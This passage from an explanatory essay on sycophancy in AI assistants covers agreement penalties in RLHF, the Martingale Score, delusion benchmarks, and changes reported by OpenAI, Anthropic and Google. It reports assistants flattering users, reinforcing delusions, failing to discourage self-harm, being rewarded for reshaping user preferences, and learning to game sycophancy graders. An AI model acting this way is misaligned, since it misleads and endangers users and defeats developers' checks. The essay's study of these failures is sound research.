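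Many possible assistants would obey this rule, including one that had learned nothing at all. Shapira and colleagues choose the one whose answers stay closest to those of ordinary RLHF, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They prove that only one assistant fits this description. A developer can produce it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief, where

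λ = max(0, log(*m*₁/*m*₀) / β)

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) over the base model's endorsing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average over its other answers.

In the earlier example, raters preferred the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which gave it a reward advantage of about 0.5. The base model endorsed the false belief in 30% of its answers. With these numbers, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5 at every β, which exactly cancels the advantage. The assistant therefore endorses the belief 30% of the time after training. Without the penalty, it would do so 41% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 4. Because every endorsement loses the same amount of reward, training can still teach the assistant to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one.

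When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward (β). In the example where every endorsement earned 1 and one correction in a hundred earned 10, the penalty is 0.83 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5 it is zero, because the corrections that earned 10 already outweigh the endorsements.

The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the base model already had, so in the example three answers in ten still confirm the mistake. Reducing that rate to 10% at β = 4 would require a penalty of about 0.84. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single one that keeps the average rate of sycophancy unchanged. Suppose raters give agreement an advantage of 1 on half of the prompts and none on the other half. With a base rate of 30% and β = 1, a single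 penalty of 0.55 keeps the average at 30%, but the assistant endorses the belief 40% of the time where raters favour agreement and 20% where they don't.

#### What a developer would have to know

To penalize an assistant for agreeing with users, a developer needs a program that detects agreement. This could be a language model acting as judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a probe that reads the assistant's internal activity. Any detector will make errors, because users often imply their opinions without stating them, and an assistant can support an opinion just by choosing what to mention. Training against the detector may teach the assistant to exploit those errors.

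The developer also has to know that the user is wrong. In the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished, Myra Cheng, who led the study of quarrels, says that a model "has no idea which parts of a prompt are wrong". Penalizing agreement with a user who is right can make the model much less likely to confirm a correct belief. Suppose the base model would have confirmed the belief 90% of the time and raters don't favor agreement. At β = 4, a mistaken penalty of 0.5 would cut that rate to 55%.

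A developer could not apply the penalty to a contested question of values, such as abortion, without first declaring one side's position false. The developer could instead penalise answers that change when the user's stated opinion is reversed, which would not require deciding which side is right. But an assistant trained this way would give everyone much the same answer, and somebody would have to decide what that answer should be.

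Shapira and colleagues describe their analysis of the penalty as theoretical. They report that in 2024 Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then selecting the highest-scoring answers. Penalising a behaviour can reduce it, but it is still unclear whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of what is useful in training than cruder methods do.

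### Testing whether beliefs drift towards their starting point

Developers need a way to measure entrenchment to reduce it, but moral and political questions have no answer key. One solution uses a property of sound reasoning. People who weigh evidence properly can't predict which way new evidence will shift their beliefs, because if they expected tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident, they should already be more confident today. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

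He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to test the reasoning of language models. They record how strongly a model believes a claim before and after a step of reasoning, repeat this for many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, which is zero when the starting belief doesn't predict the change. If *M* is 0.1, two groups of questions with average starting beliefs of 40% and 60% will go from 20 points apart to 22 after one step and 32 after five. Because models' stated confidence is unreliable, GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in the reasoning.

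The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, moral and political claims from r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView claims. An instruction to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072, a difference well within the margin of error.

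A positive score doesn't prove bias, because a model that starts out too cautious would also get one. If it gives 60% to things that are nearly always true, it should become more confident as it thinks. This probably doesn't explain the positive scores on the forecasts, because higher scores there went with worse accuracy. At a score of about 0.04, the models did worse than if they had given every event a 50% chance. There is no such accuracy check for the moral and political claims, where scores were highest.

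The test can also miss entrenchment. In the circular reasoning that Batista and Griffiths analysed, each user becomes more certain while the average belief does not change, so the test score is zero.

He's experiments involved no users, so the results concern how models reason by themselves. The researchers suggest extending the method to sycophancy and using the score as a training target, but they have tried neither. A company could apply the same formula to people by asking how confident they are before and after a conversation, but it would also need to check their accuracy where possible.

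### Benchmarks for flattery and delusion

Most tests of sycophancy score the assistant's replies. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark published in September, follows conversations over several turns and aims not to penalise empathy. If training penalises an assistant for saying "that sounds painful", the assistant will learn to be cold, which won't make its answers more truthful.

Spiral-Bench tests AI assistants for the behaviours reported in delusional spirals. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a language model plays a user in 20-turn conversations that begin from 30 prompts, on subjects such as conspiracies and AI consciousness. GPT-5 then grades the assistant's replies on nine criteria, including whether it pushes back and whether it reinforces a delusion. The test is inexpensive to repeat, but it doesn't involve real users.

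*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. It took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. After each user message, a new model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Another language model then checked the reply for behaviours seen in the spirals.

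| Model | Delusional replies | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% |

"Delusional" covers four behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion. The original replies in the logs were delusional 86.2% of the time, but that figure is a poor baseline because the researchers had picked excerpts for their harmful replies. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, yet its replies were delusional only 50.3% of the time when it answered the same messages again. The fairest measure of OpenAI's progress is therefore the fall from 50.3% to 15.6%. That progress was uneven, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 32.3%, lower than GPT-4o.

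A model with a low sycophancy score can still respond poorly to someone in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest sycophancy score, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the replies scored for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A developer that optimised for low sycophancy alone might choose the wrong model.

Longer conversation histories also led to worse replies. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A hundred extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Brooks and his chatbot exchanged more than a million words, so tests on short excerpts probably make assistants look safer than they would be in a conversation like his.

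Each new reply went only to the grader, so the test can't show whether a better answer early on would have changed what the user wrote next.

### What developers say they have changed

#### OpenAI

OpenAI had a written rule against flattery before its GPT-4o update failed. In early 2025, The Decoder reported that the expanded Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, called for "a firm sounding board" rather than a source of praise. But the rule did little good without tests of whether the model followed it. OpenAI said, in an account quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it had no deployment tests that tracked sycophancy.

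The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy while training GPT-5, released in August 2025, and used the score as a reward signal. This method loosely resembles the agreement penalty. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones.

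OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents the test result as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. The prompts were designed to provoke flattery, so neither number is the rate in ordinary use. All these figures are self-reported. OpenAI also trained the models on one sycophancy score and then judged them by another, so some of the improvement may come from models learning what a grader looks for. The fall in delusional replies that Moore's team measured is independent evidence that something improved, though it concerns a later model and a different behaviour.

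In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* claims a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations. When OpenAI released the next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, it acknowledged that the new model did slightly worse than the October model on tests of mental health and emotional reliance.

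OpenAI found it harder to remove GPT-4o than to improve on it. It withdrew the model when GPT-5 arrived, but restored it within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would finally retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it recalled that some of these customers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o, which would be about 700,000 people even if ChatGPT had no more weekly users than in summer 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some had begun building their own versions of the model.

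#### Google and Anthropic

In April 2026 Google announced in *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) that it had trained its Gemini assistant not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". The announcement includes no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the assistant's behavior changed.

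Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations, about 38,000 of which were requests for personal guidance from separate users. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic worked on relationships first because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

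Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write made-up relationship problems. During training, Claude gave two answers to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. To test the result, Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved on other kinds of guidance too. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic reported a further reduction in Opus 4.8.

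These results are also self-reported, and Claude models did the grading. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data. Risky behaviours also did not all decline together. In Moore and colleagues' test, 27.0% of Opus 4.7's replies showed the relational behaviours seen in spirals, such as expressing romantic feelings, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

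#### Written rules

Published rules now cover more than flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec includes the principle "Seek the truth together". Under Anthropic's constitution, guidance should be honest and preserve users' autonomy, and the company has begun to report on both in the documents it publishes with new models. Critics can hold a company to such rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar case for a clear public framework. However, most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and outside developers can override, so a business that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models may be able to make it more agreeable than ChatGPT.

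### Hearing the other side

To reduce the risk of having their beliefs reinforced, users can leave their own opinion out of a question or ask for the strongest case against that opinion. In Chandra's simulations, warnings and a ban on invented facts both reduced the risk but did not remove it, because a truthful bot could still choose which fact to report.

If that bot had to report both of the facts it drew in each round, it could not select between them. Even a naive user would then be right to treat the facts as a fair sample, and her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood would drop from about 15% to under 0.8%. A real assistant chooses from thousands of facts, so it can still slant a list of points for and against. But this is harder than slanting a single reply, for which the assistant needs to find only one point in the user's favour.

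Experiments with people give some support to showing both sides. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant, which regularly raised opposing arguments, brought people's choices closer together, and the corrective version of GPT-4o moved people's mistaken financial beliefs closer to the truth. But deliberate opposition is not always the best design, because an assistant that always argues against the user still selects its evidence according to the user's opinion. In the number puzzle, people found the rule only about half as often with examples chosen to contradict their guess as with random ones.

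He and colleagues also tested debates in which a model argues with a copy of itself. On forecasts, the Martingale Scores for debates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On decisions about scientific papers, all 18 scores were positive, and many were higher than those for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The two copies share the same knowledge and blind spots, so a debate between them may provide less opposition than it appears to.

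Most of these designs also depend on users wanting them. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the version that disagreed with them, and the people who most need counter-arguments are unlikely to ask for them. A developer could show opposing arguments by default, though this would lower its ratings somewhat. It could also ask for ratings later. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases where Claude might have undermined people's judgment. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports that the affected users at first rated these conversations positively. Ratings collected as soon as a conversation ends would therefore reward such conversations.

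### Training that allows for its own influence

Ratings collected later help only if the assistant hasn't changed what the user wants in the meantime. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) argues that standard training treats people's preferences as fixed, so it may reward an AI for changing those preferences to make people easier to please.

Suppose a user who cares about accuracy would rate an honest assistant 7 out of 10 and a flattering one 5. After months of flattery, he wants praise and rates the flattering assistant 9. A developer who only collects ratings will conclude that flattery works best. The developer could avoid that conclusion by judging both assistants by the user's original preferences, but the same rule would count against a tutor who taught a reluctant pupil to enjoy mathematics. Requiring approval under both the original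 and the later preferences would still rule out the tutor along with the flatterer.

Carroll's team compared eight ways to define what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious. The team also found that shortening the period over which training counts rewards can partly reduce the incentive to change people, since the reward for doing so arrives late. This creates a dilemma for companies that want to train for long-term satisfaction instead of quick clicks. A longer period lets training account for advice that turned out badly, but it also increases an assistant's incentive to reshape its users' tastes.

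Developers could reduce the problem by tracking where opinions come from. Huang and colleagues' small models learned to discount repeated evidence when every report came with its history. Real feedback has no such labels, but a company could collect ratings from people who seldom use its assistant and compare them with heavy users' ratings. A difference would not prove that the assistant had influenced the heavy users, because the two groups may have differed to begin with.

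#### Randomised trials

Random assignment would remove that doubt. Qiu and colleagues have called for such experiments on real users, and companies already carry out the first part of one when they give different versions of an assistant to different people. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5 and measured how sycophantic the replies were. If it had also asked those users a few questions some weeks later, it could have learned whether the less sycophantic version left them better informed or less confident in their mistaken beliefs.

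A trial could easily include enough people to detect very small effects. It would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for any laboratory study to detect. A trial could also measure whether an assistant changes people's minds. Anthropic notes that transcripts don't show whether Claude did this or whom people would have asked instead, and it proposes interviewing users afterwards.

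To test the collective loop, the company would also have to train a separate model on each group's ratings and compare the two models' answers. If the groups had used assistants with different leanings, and each new model showed the same leanings as its group's assistant, the influence would have passed through people and back into training. The company would have to keep users in different groups from influencing one another, perhaps by assigning whole towns to groups instead of individuals.

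Such trials raise an ethical problem, since some users would receive a version that the company suspects is worse for them. The company could reduce this problem by asking for consent, or by comparing two versions it would have been willing to release anyway. Not running a trial doesn't protect users, because they still receive whichever version the company chooses, and nobody finds out how it affects them.

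### The costs of a less agreeable assistant

An assistant that looks for things to dispute will sometimes dispute true claims, and will waste the time of people who only want help with a letter. It may also hurt people who need comfort before they can take advice. OpenAI admits that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, though it says other improvements in GPT-5 made up for this. OpenAI also let users choose among personalities, from supportive to sarcastic, and reports that all of them met its standard on sycophancy. If that is right, users can choose a warm tone without getting an assistant that accepts their mistakes.

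The people who wanted GPT-4o back were adults who knew its reputation and still preferred it, which raises a harder question about paternalism. A company has good reason to overrule them if the product endangers some of its users, and it does not have to keep selling every product that people like. It has less reason to overrule someone who merely enjoys praise for their poems. A sensible compromise would let people choose encouragement on matters of taste, but the assistant would still correct them about medicines, money or a mistaken belief that they had broken widely used encryption.

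Correction also gives developers more influence over opinion. To penalise agreement with false beliefs, a company must decide which beliefs are false, and it will sometimes be wrong, as GPT-4o was about several financial misconceptions. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 had 30% less political bias than its earlier models. That figure is also self-reported, and it depends on OpenAI's view of what a neutral answer looks like. Governments have views on neutrality too, and a US executive order in July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI out of federal agencies.

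The remedies can work against each other. An assistant that stops mirroring its users and gives them all its own best answer is less likely to entrench any one person's mistake, but if that answer is wrong, millions of people will hear the same error. An assistant would limit both dangers by presenting several well-argued positions on contested questions and firmly correcting users only on matters that evidence can settle, though the developer would still have to decide which questions are contested.
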